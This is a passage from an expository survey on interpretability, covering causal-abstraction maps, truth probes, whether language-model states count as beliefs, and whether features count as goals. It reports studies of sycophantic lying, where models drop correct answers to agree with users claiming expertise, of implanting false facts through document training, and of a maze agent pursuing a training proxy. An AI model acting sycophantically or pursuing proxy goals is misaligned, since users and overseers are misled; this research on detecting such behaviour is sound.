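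The theorem holds because every input has its own activation, so a sufficiently complicated φ can identify which input an activation came from and compute the carry itself. When mapping back, it can return an activation that makes the network output whatever the algorithm requires. The map therefore does the algorithm's computation, much as a lookup table can decode truth from an untrained network.

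The experiments show that this can happen in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used the task with Mary and John and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible neural network as φ, they matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia language models of every size they tried. They could also match it to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, the relevant variables were easier to find with rotations in the early layers than in the third. This difference disappeared with the flexible map, so the experiment no longer indicated where the network kept the variables.

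### Limits on the mapping

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. With rotations, the scores for the largest Pythia model rose during training roughly as its ability to do the task improved, as the scores of a useful measure should. But restricting φ to linear maps assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, and some networks seem not to. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. They recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity, as researchers have long sought for probes.

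Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. The flexible maps scored well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that were not used to train them. A map that had found how the model tracks names should have worked on new ones too. This test takes little effort and would have exposed the most far-fetched matches, but a map can pass it without being faithful.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linearity is not a sufficient safeguard. They set out to find a rule that no competent speaker of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs ("the woman next to the counter are"). They used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. Swapping one of these coordinates in Pythia 1B made the model behave as if it followed the rule. The map had linked a direction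 that distinguishes the subjects' gender to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. The same trick links h₂ to h₃ in the three-number network, except that here the model may use both directions elsewhere.

The same thing happened with the carry in addition, which is a more plausible feature than the rule about gender. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations failed to find the carry, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions it found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. The model evidently doesn't rely on those two dimensions to add, unless other components compensated for their removal, which the researchers acknowledge is possible.

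Limiting how far such maps can stretch an activation would exclude only some of them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets such a limit by defining representations using only linear maps that cannot lengthen any activation. This would block constructions that depend on amplifying a small difference. It would still allow rotations, which do not lengthen activations, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

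*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this may not determine which part of the network represents which variable. To determine this, the researcher has to assign each variable a separate block of the network and test the blocks individually.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues also offer a way to recognize a parasite. They moved activations to many points in the two dimensions they had found with their map and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, activations from singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. For the carry, activations from sums with and without one formed clearly separate groups, but both groups lay in a region where the output stayed the same, so moving an activation from one group towards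 the other did not change the answer. The answer changed only when the researchers moved the activation in a second direction, at right angles to the one that separates the groups.

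## When a truth-tracking feature counts as a belief

A network can use a truth-tracking feature that is not much like a belief. For example, a language model might have a direction for whether a statement is true, which later layers use only to choose between a full stop and an exclamation mark. Removing the direction would change the output, so the model does use it. But a belief would also affect what the model infers, recommends and does wherever the belief is relevant.

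Herrmann and Levinstein try to specify what a belief requires beyond tracking truth. They look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it a level of confidence, and that the model combines with other information to determine its output. Such a tag is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They see no need to add Harding's requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, because any tag for truth can be attached to a false sentence.

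Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs seem to fail for language models. If someone would rather get a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows, we can infer that they think rain is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar, and Herrmann and Levinstein thought that its text provided too little behaviour to infer beliefs from. Models now carry out long tasks as agents, which gives researchers more behaviour to study. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report that a single degree of belief, inferred from a highly capable model's outputs, helps to predict its responses to new prompts. Looking inside still has an advantage because researchers can alter an activation and see what changes.

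### Accuracy and the word "not"

Accuracy requires a probe for the state to be mostly right about statements on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. If the probe gives levels of confidence, Herrmann and Levinstein would score them with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which people get the best expected score only by reporting their actual confidence. The Brier score, for example, penalizes a confidence p by (1 − p)² if the statement is true and by p² if it is false. Someone who is 70% confident expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 0.7, and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 0.9.

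The reason for this criterion is that true beliefs should help explain why a model succeeds. A model that suggests good train routes presumably does so partly because it has the right information about where cities are. If the state we called its beliefs were usually wrong about cities, and these errors never affected the routes, something else would have to explain the model's success.

Accuracy alone can't show which property a probe has found, because researchers can label only settled statements, which excludes ones like "humans have free will." Among settled statements, the true ones are nearly always also the ones that scientists accept, that most Westerners believe and that anyone can easily check online, so a probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would also score well.

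A probe can appear to track truth by responding to a cruder property that matches truth only in affirmative sentences. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their datasets contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layers and the training method. Training the probes on some negated sentences did not solve the problem. A probe could fail like this if it responded to whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, because it would then be right about every affirmative sentence and wrong about every negated one.

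In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this pattern in only some of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, they had an AUROC of about 0 on negated sentences, meaning that they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well.

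Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Then t × s is +1 whenever the city is in the country mentioned, whether or not the sentence is negated. At layer 7, a direction for t × s accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction for t alone accounted for about 10%. At layer 12 they each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the direction for t dominated. An earlier study of layer 12 alone had concluded that models represent truth in two dimensions, but Poulis and colleagues think it found two because the computation is only partly complete at that layer.

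A probe can therefore fail on negation because it reads too early a layer of the model. This probably doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, since accuracy was poor at every layer Levinstein and Herrmann used. The model's ability may matter too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently when sentences are negated.

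### Coherence and probes trained on consistency

Coherence requires a probe's probabilities for related sentences to be consistent. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. It should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same probability as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein also ask for what they call richness, meaning that a method that works on single sentences should also work on logical combinations of them.

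Theories of rational belief also require coherence, and without it we couldn't tell what a model believed. For example, a probe might indicate that the model accepts "seven is larger than two" but rejects "two is smaller than seven". People aren't perfectly coherent, so Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make talk of belief helpful.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing any of the answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the two probabilities should still add up to 1. The truth probes that Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) trained without labels rely on this idea. Each example is a pair, a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and training reduces the average over all pairs of the loss

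[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared bracket penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the other term penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. The following table gives the loss for different probabilities assigned to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and its negation.

| p(Sydney is the capital) | p(Sydney is not the capital) | Inconsistency term | Indecision term | Loss |
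|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe that follows the popular misconception that Sydney is Australia's capital has the same loss as one that follows the truth. The loss also rewards extreme answers, so the probe's probabilities do not measure the model's confidence.

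In fact, any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair can bring the loss down to zero. Suppose we toss a coin for each pair and let c be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A probe with p(x⁺) = c and p(x⁻) = 1 − c has a loss of

[c − c]² + min(c, 1 − c)² = 0

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2023. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the result as showing that for any probe trained this way, there is an arbitrary other probe with an identical loss. A linear probe can't reproduce coin tosses on new sentences, so in practice it will find some property that is prominent in the activations. That property could be truth, what most Westerners believe, or what a person mentioned in the text would say. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the method failed to reveal the model's knowledge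 when truth was not the most prominent feature. Still, Burns and colleagues' probes often gave better answers than the model gave when asked directly, so truth, or something close to it, is often prominent enough for a probe to find.

Coherent beliefs should also respond to evidence. Schouten and colleagues gave models a premise, such as that four children are playing in some water, followed by a conclusion, such as that the children are wet. They measured how the premise changed the probability a probe assigned to the conclusion. In one test, which used Llama 2 7B, school science questions and a probe trained without premises, the average probability was 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 when the premises supported the conclusion and 0.24 when they contradicted it.

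The probe was responding partly to the presence of other text, whether or not that text was relevant, even though its behavior looks like a belief responding to evidence. When the researchers replaced the premises with random characters, the probe's output moved about as much, on average, as it had with the real premises. Unrelated premises moved it about 90% as much. Training the probe on examples with premises helped, but random characters still had 52% of the effect of the real premises, and unrelated premises had 58%.

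### One direction or several

Uniformity requires a model to represent truth with the same internal state, read in the same way, on every subject. A direction that pointed towards truth for cities and towards falsehood for numbers would fail, because we would have to read it differently for each. Herrmann and Levinstein say this criterion is pragmatic. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers want to train a probe on settled questions and then use it where they don't know what the model believes. They couldn't do that if the representation changed with the subject. What counts as uniform also depends on the method. If truth appeared in later layers for more complex sentences, the representation would still count as uniform for a method that could predict the right layer.

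*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional truths (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. But the probes largely failed to detect sycophantic lying (AUROC of about 0.55), in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The training that turns a base model into a chat model seems to contribute to this failure. In a comparison that didn't include all five types, the AUROC on sycophantic lying was 0.74 for the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 for the chat version.

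Some of these answers may not be lies. A mathematical answer from a user with a doctorate in mathematics is evidence, and a model that adopts it may have partly changed its own verdict. In that case, a truth probe should not class the new answer as a falsehood.

Difficulty also limits uniformity. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, and it had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was there in another form. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one without the question. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more uniform.

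Angles between directions can exaggerate such differences. Suppose activations have two numbers that vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of only 0.01. The probe directions a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, which suggests that they nearly oppose each other. Yet the two probes mostly agree, because the number on which they differ hardly varies. Ying and colleagues therefore use a cosine that takes the variation into account:

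similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores, 0.83 in the example, so it makes sense that it predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer from one dataset to another (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine).

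A model can have a shared truth direction even when probes transfer poorly between datasets. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, including the lies, it did well on every one. They then removed four general directions of this kind from the activations and trained new probes on single subjects. These probes were still accurate on their own subject but close to chance on the others. The model therefore has both general and specialized truth directions.

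Steering with the specialized directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering with the general direction unexpectedly lowered it slightly. The direction that best satisfies uniformity may therefore play no part in producing truthful answers. If uniformity and use pick out different states, use seems the better guide to belief, because uniformity mainly serves the interpreter's convenience. In that case, a probe for one subject may not reveal the model's beliefs about another.

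### Use in the role of a belief

The use criterion requires the model to tend to rely on the state as it would rely on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. After the model recommends the umbrella, the researcher finds the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry", shifts it towards falsehood and asks again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which gives at least some protection, it was using the state as a belief.

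A belief's effect depends on everything else that goes into a decision, so there is rarely one correct change to look for when the belief changes. An honest adviser and a swindler both do better with true beliefs, but they say different things. Grammar is easier to test, because changing a subject from plural to singular should change "are" to "is". Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted activations along a truth direction and found that the model changed its answer when asked whether a statement was true. This is useful evidence, but a direction that affects only whether the model says "true" or "false" has a very narrow role.

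Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models retract wrong answers without being asked to. They gave three models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton. They kept an answer only if the model's replies to simpler questions, such as where Clinton was born, showed that it had the information to recognize the mistake. Then they let the model continue writing after the answer. Depending on the model and the dataset, it retracted between 1.5% and 26% of the wrong answers.

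Yang and Jia trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers in three other question sets, which contained no examples of retraction. On the new answers, the probes were poor at detecting which were correct but much better at predicting which the model would retract. Steering confirmed the connection, as pushing the activation at the last token of an answer towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, right and wrong, while pushing it towards "correct" reduced retractions almost to zero.

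These results fit Chalmers's distinction between stored beliefs and current judgements. The model has stored the fact about Clinton's birthplace, but while writing the answer, its current judgement is that the answer is fine. A probe trained on truth seems to have found that current judgement, which can be wrong.

The direction affects more than whether the model stops writing. Steering towards disbelief did make the models less likely to stop straight after the answer, and they often added details such as the person's birthplace, which gave them a chance to notice the mistake. But when Yang and Jia forced the model to continue by adding the word "is", steering still increased its attention to the answer. They also tried the direction on school mathematics problems in which Llama 3.1 8B had made a mistake partway through. Steering towards disbelief at the mistake led the model to the right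 final answer in 20% of cases. So the direction has a role in at least two kinds of task, although they chose the steering strengths by hand to make the method work.

Schouten and colleagues tested another role of belief, supporting inferences. In Llama 2 13B, they moved a premise's activations away from truth along a truth direction, then measured where the conclusion fell along that direction. Conclusions that the premises supported became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, while those that the premises contradicted became more probable. The effect is modest, but it fits how belief works, since a person who stops believing an argument's premises should become less sure of its conclusion.

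Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria together. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on individual attention heads, the units that perform attention within a layer. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering them along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. Coherence, measured with calibrated probes and by applying probes to other datasets, was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions consistent across subjects. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging.

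Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. One is a minimal form of functionalism, which counts a state as a belief if it plays the right causal role. The evidence for use and uniformity is somewhat weaker than this conclusion implies. Steering can work along a direction that the model does not normally use. Ying and colleagues also found a direction that was consistent across subjects, but steering with it made answers slightly worse. The strongest case for a belief-like state would be a single direction that passed all four tests and whose removal also damaged the model's inferences and choices.

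### Facts that researchers planted

Planted facts allow a more direct test, because researchers know what the model is supposed to believe. Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of planting a fact: training on documents, editing particular weights, and stating the fact in the prompt. For the prompt, they used the most convincing of 20 versions written by Claude. Editing weights rarely produced anything like an integrated belief.

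Researchers tested whether models would apply an implanted false fact without being asked about it. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models passed most of these tests whether they got the fact from training documents or from a prompt. The fact could also affect answers on distantly related topics. For example, a model given a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

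When another model argued against the planted fact for four turns and pointed out the contradictions it led to, models that had the fact only from a prompt often gave it up. Document-trained models usually defended it unless it was blatantly false. Telling them that they had been trained on a falsehood and should answer from first principles made only a slight difference. Longer reasoning didn't help either. In one case, Qwen3 32B noted that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on the planted 450°F.

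The ordinary truth probe did not reveal this difference in depth, because it classed most planted falsehoods as true in prompted models too. Its classification may have been correct at the time, since a prompted model was going along with the prompt when the researchers took the reading, but it did not show how long the model's judgement would last. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to remove the difference in depth by training models on documents that fitted whatever facts the prompt contained. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the facts were still easier to dislodge in conversation than those planted by document training alone.

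A reasonable person gives up a belief when someone shows that it leads to contradictions, so resistance to argument isn't always a sign of belief. It is more useful to compare how firmly a model holds the claim with how firmly it holds ordinary facts under similar pressure. Failures of coherence are more telling. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked for errors in a text that stated it. Saying without qualification that this model believed the law, or that it didn't, would be misleading.

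### Whose belief the probe reads

Language models process text by and about many people, and often write in a voice that is not their own. A probe that classifies statements as true or false may be tracking the model's own judgment, the current speaker's, a fictional character's, or common opinion. Ordinary test sets cannot separate these, because all four usually agree on statements such as "Paris is in France."

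According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues think that truth directions could arise simply because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. If someone has just written that the moon landing was faked, a model will predict their next sentence better by giving more probability to another false statement. A feature that develops for this purpose could track how reliable the current speaker is as well as which statements are true.

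Lampinen and colleagues tested how a "factuality" direction behaves during conversations. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, pairing each with both "yes" and "no", and recorded activations at the answer. With nothing else in the prompt, the direction separated right answers from wrong ones. Then they told the model it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, the separation reversed, so the direction had apparently tracked which answer the model should give rather than which was true.

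They fixed this by training the probe on opposite-day examples too. The new direction followed the facts on opposite day but reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model's side of the dialogue described the spiritual power of chakras and ended with a claim to be a god. By then, the probe scored right answers to questions about chakras lower than wrong ones, while its scores for general science questions changed little. The model's own accuracy likewise fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones.

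The direction's classifications also changed with the model's role. In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the classifications switched back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. It made little difference whether Gemma had produced a conversation itself or the researchers had replayed one written by another model. A science-fiction story with similar content had much less effect, presumably because the model was telling the story rather than taking a position in it. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and that its beliefs had not fundamentally changed.

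That seems right for the scripted argument, since someone who argues both sides of a case does not change their mind with each speech. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable beliefs must be over time, but they suggest that some should survive new information within a conversation. A direction that reverses whenever the speaker changes is better described as tracking what the current speaker treats as true. The researchers read the activations only after the answer was in the text, so they could not test whether the direction had caused the model's own answers.

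Ying and colleagues found a case where probes reliably tracked neither the model's verdict nor the user's expectations. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled true statements as the lies. Under these labels, a probe that tracked plain truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The actual AUROC was again about 0.55.

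Researchers can use stories to separate a character's belief from the facts. In a typical story, Anna sees a block in a red box and leaves the room, and someone moves it to a blue box. Anna still believes it is in the red box. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained separate probes for what a character believes and for what an all-seeing observer would believe. Probes on many attention heads could predict the observer's belief. Probes on most heads predicted the character's belief no better than the baseline, but those on one group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. A probe for what is true in a story can therefore rely on a different part of the network from a probe for what a character believes.

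In 2025, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* traced how a model answers a question about a character. The model first marks characters, objects and their states by whether each came first or second in the story. If Anna fills a bottle with tea and Ben fills a cup with coffee, the model marks Anna, the bottle and the tea as "first", and Ben, the cup and the coffee as "second". It keeps one copy of a mark with the earlier word, as an address, and puts another on a later word, as a pointer. When the question requires it, attention at the later word uses the pointer to find the matching address and retrieve the information there. This retrieval is a lookback, and the study found three that together track what the characters believe.

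The model may not assemble a character's belief until a question calls for it, so an earlier probe for the belief that Ben's cup contains coffee might find only marks and the separate pieces of information that make up the belief. A negative result at that point would show only that the model had not yet assembled the belief, and the model might still be able to track it.

*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* raises a different problem, which is that the same part of the activation can hold an answer such as "blue" whether the question is about a character's belief or about reality. The study found such a part in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers located it using questions about beliefs, then swapped its contents while the model answered questions about reality. The swap moved the answers 87% to 95% of the way toward the swapped-in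 answer, compared with 3% for the control. A separate part of the activation, which the study calls a router, selects whether the model answers from the character's belief or from reality.

In these models, a researcher could use a probe on the shared part to learn that the current answer is "blue", but not whether the model treats this as a fact or as someone's opinion. The information about whose belief it is lies elsewhere in the model, so the researcher would have to read both places to attribute a belief to the model itself.

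Common opinion is harder to separate from the model's own belief, because the model learned most of its facts from what people write. Popular misconceptions, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, can help separate the two if the model can give the right answer when accuracy matters. If the probe's output matches the misconception while the model uses the correct fact in its plans and calculations, the probe has probably found a representation of what people say. Nobody can build such a test for questions on which experts disagree, and these are often the questions where people most want to know what a model believes.

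### Whether beliefs have to be accurate

Accuracy may seem an odd criterion, because beliefs can be false. A person whose teachers misled them about everything would still have beliefs. Slocum and colleagues' models treated a false oven temperature as true, much as they treated real facts, and its being false would be a strange reason to deny that the models believed it.

Herrmann and Levinstein answer with the principle of charity, which philosophers such as Donald Davidson developed to explain how we interpret people whose language we don't know. Suppose a stranger says something as it starts to rain. We can't work out what her words mean or what she thinks unless we assume that she is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Once we understand her, we can discover that she has many false beliefs about economics. Likewise, the accuracy requirement applies only to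 statements where the model has had every chance to learn the truth. Once researchers have found an internal state that is accurate on those statements, they can use it to look for the model's errors elsewhere.

Accuracy, then, is more like a way of calibrating an instrument than part of what belief is. Yang and Jia's probes, for example, were accurate on ordinary questions, which gives us reason to think they measure belief. They were much less accurate on the models' own wrong answers, where they predicted the models' behavior better than the facts did. If we had required accuracy on those answers too, we would have rejected the probes for detecting the kind of false belief that researchers want to find.

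One could instead require beliefs to be reasonable given the evidence. David Lewis's version of charity is close to this, since he would attribute to someone the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein find this attractive in theory but hard to apply, because nobody can say which falsehoods it would be reasonable to accept after reading most of the internet. They also think that true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones. They make an exception for models trained on specially chosen data. A model trained only on falsehoods might have reasonable beliefs that were nearly all false, so accuracy would be the wrong test for it.

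The reply from charity is convincing for ordinary models, but it assumes that false beliefs take the same internal form as true ones. This assumption seems to hold for plausible falsehoods planted by document training, since even Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe missed every planted falsehood about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Ying and colleagues' results suggest that the form may be different for mistakes that a model picks up in other ways, such as by deferring to a confident user. A probe calibrated on settled facts could then miss those mistakes, and its high accuracy on the settled facts would not reveal the problem.

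## When an internal feature counts as a goal

Researchers can calibrate a truth probe on settled facts, but not a goal probe, because a goal is neither true nor false. Someone who wants the kitchen painted isn't mistaken just because it hasn't been painted yet. Philosophers say that beliefs and goals differ in direction of fit, meaning that a mismatch with the world is a reason to revise a belief but a reason to act on a goal.

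*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) explains the difference between a goal and a belief with a grocery list. If the list includes milk but the bag has none, the shopper has to get some when it is a shopping list, but the list is wrong when it is an inventory of the bag. The same words can serve as either, depending on how someone uses them.

Millikan calls the shopping list directive and the inventory descriptive, and proposes that some representations are both at once. She calls these pushmi-pullyu representations, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance, for example, describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there. The bees need no separate goal to act on the dance, whereas a purely descriptive state is useless to an animal that cannot combine it with a goal.

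In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that theories like Millikan's make every representation both a description and an instruction. A descriptive state must prompt some range of behaviours to be useful, so on these theories it would also carry the instruction to do one of them. Shea replies that an instruction such as "do this, or that, or the other" would not explain why any particular behaviour succeeded, so there is no reason to include it in the state's content.

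### Directive content and desire

On Shea's account, a state R has the directive content "produce C" if R producing C helps directly explain how the system performs its task functions. R has the descriptive content "C obtains" if the explanation depends on C being the case when R occurs, not on R bringing C about. A descriptive state is useful because C probably already obtains, which would make a directive state pointless.

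A single state can have both directive and descriptive content. A motor command to raise the right arm has the directive content that the arm should go up. Before the arm moves, other parts of the nervous system respond to the same command by tensing muscles in the legs and pelvis to keep the body balanced. They use the command as a sign that the arm will soon be up, so it also has descriptive content. A directive state can concern either an end or a means. An animal might have one state for "get sugar" and another for "move the right hand to this spot".

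Other philosophers set stricter requirements than Shea. Carolyn Price holds that a state has directive content only if it can lead to its outcome through different behaviours in different circumstances. Imogen Dickie requires the system to stop once it detects that the outcome has occurred. Shea treats such abilities as signs of sophistication, not as minimum requirements. Ward (2026) adapts Ramsey's job description challenge to directive states and sides with the stricter view, arguing that a directive representation must contribute to an outcome in a way that is separable from any particular behaviour. Shea's lower standard seems reasonable for directive content in general. But a goal in the ordinary sense specifies an outcome without specifying the behaviour that produces it, so Price's and Ward's requirement is the better guide to whether an internal feature counts as a goal.

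In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske treats a basic desire as an internal state that makes some outcome reinforcing. Hunger makes food reinforcing, so a hungry animal tends to repeat whatever got it food. Hunger is therefore a desire for food. New outcomes can also become reinforcing. If a light has often come on together with food, a rat will learn to do things that switch on the light, even when no food follows. Shea takes this as strong evidence that an internal state that used to describe the light can come to direct the rat to switch it on.

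### Having a function and having a goal

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks what a trained system needs beyond a function in order to have a goal. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood but does not pursue anything. Butlin's test case is AlexNet, which sorts images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for agency because it learns to produce certain outputs when its internal states indicate certain things, but Butlin thinks it would be odd to call it an agent.

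He finds the missing ingredient in the form of the training. After each image, AlexNet receives the correct label, and its answer has no effect on which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a score instead of the correct answer, and its outputs affect the situations it meets later. It can therefore learn to do things that pay off only after several more steps. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

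error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door to a room with a box, that opening the box earns 10 points, and that γ is 0.9. Pressing the lever earns nothing by itself. Once the system has learned that opening the box is worth 10, the error for the lever is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for the lever rises. It will eventually prefer the lever to a nearby prize of 2 points that leads nowhere.

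Butlin proposes that a system has goals when it learns to produce outputs because of what those outputs make possible later. A network trained on labelled examples to copy a reinforcement learner's every move would have no goals in this sense. A reinforcement learner would keep its goals after engineers froze its weights. Language models with only pretraining do not qualify, since their predictions during training have no effect on the text they see next. Developers now train many models further by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, and these models probably do qualify.

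On Butlin's account, the goal belongs to the whole system, and no activation has to represent it. Brooks similarly denied that his robots contained explicit goals. Butlin says that his is not an account of having a goal in mind.

### What a goal claim needs

None of these philosophers offers a test for activations in a neural network, but three conditions can be inferred from their accounts. First, the feature should select the outcome the system works towards, so that different values go with different outcomes. Second, while the feature's value stays the same, the system should change its means when its circumstances or beliefs change. Third, when researchers edit the feature, the system should pursue the new outcome by means that suit that outcome.

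The last condition is easy to misjudge because changing what an agent believes can have the same immediate effect as changing what it wants. For example, an agent looking for cheese might keep an up-to-date map that shows the cheese at A and a key at B. The following table shows where the agent goes after each of two edits.

| Edit | Where the agent goes | Where it goes if someone moves the key to C |
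|---|---|---|
| None | A | A |
| Change the cheese's position on the map to B | B | B |
| Change the goal from cheese to key | B | C |

Both edits send the agent to B at first. Only after the key moves does its behaviour show which edit changed the goal.

Other features can be mistaken for goals in much the same way. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on an agent that has been told to fetch a key, and the probe works well. The probe may be detecting any of the following.

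| What the probe may have found | What it would register | How to tell it from a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The target's position | The key is in the far corner | Tell the agent to avoid the key. The position stays the same but the goal does not. |
| The instruction | The prompt contains "fetch the key" | Put the same words in a story that gives the agent no reason to obey them. |
| The next action | The agent is about to turn left | Block the way to the left. The next action changes but the goal should not. |

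The training reward can also be mistaken for a goal, but unlike an internal feature, it is a number that the training program computes outside the network. An agent may well have a feature that predicts how much reward it is about to receive, but predicting reward is not the same as pursuing it. The reward also doesn't determine which outcome the agent will pursue in new situations. If two outcomes always occurred together in training, they would have earned the same reward, and the agent could have learned to pursue either one.

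### An agent looking for cheese

This happened with a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in mazes. It receives a small picture of the maze and chooses one step at a time. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

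Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the network's goals in its behaviour and in its activations. They first collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at a "decision square". The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Using only three distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision square, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was nearby. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, although walls make it irrelevant to an efficient route. They concluded that the network pursues more than one goal and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

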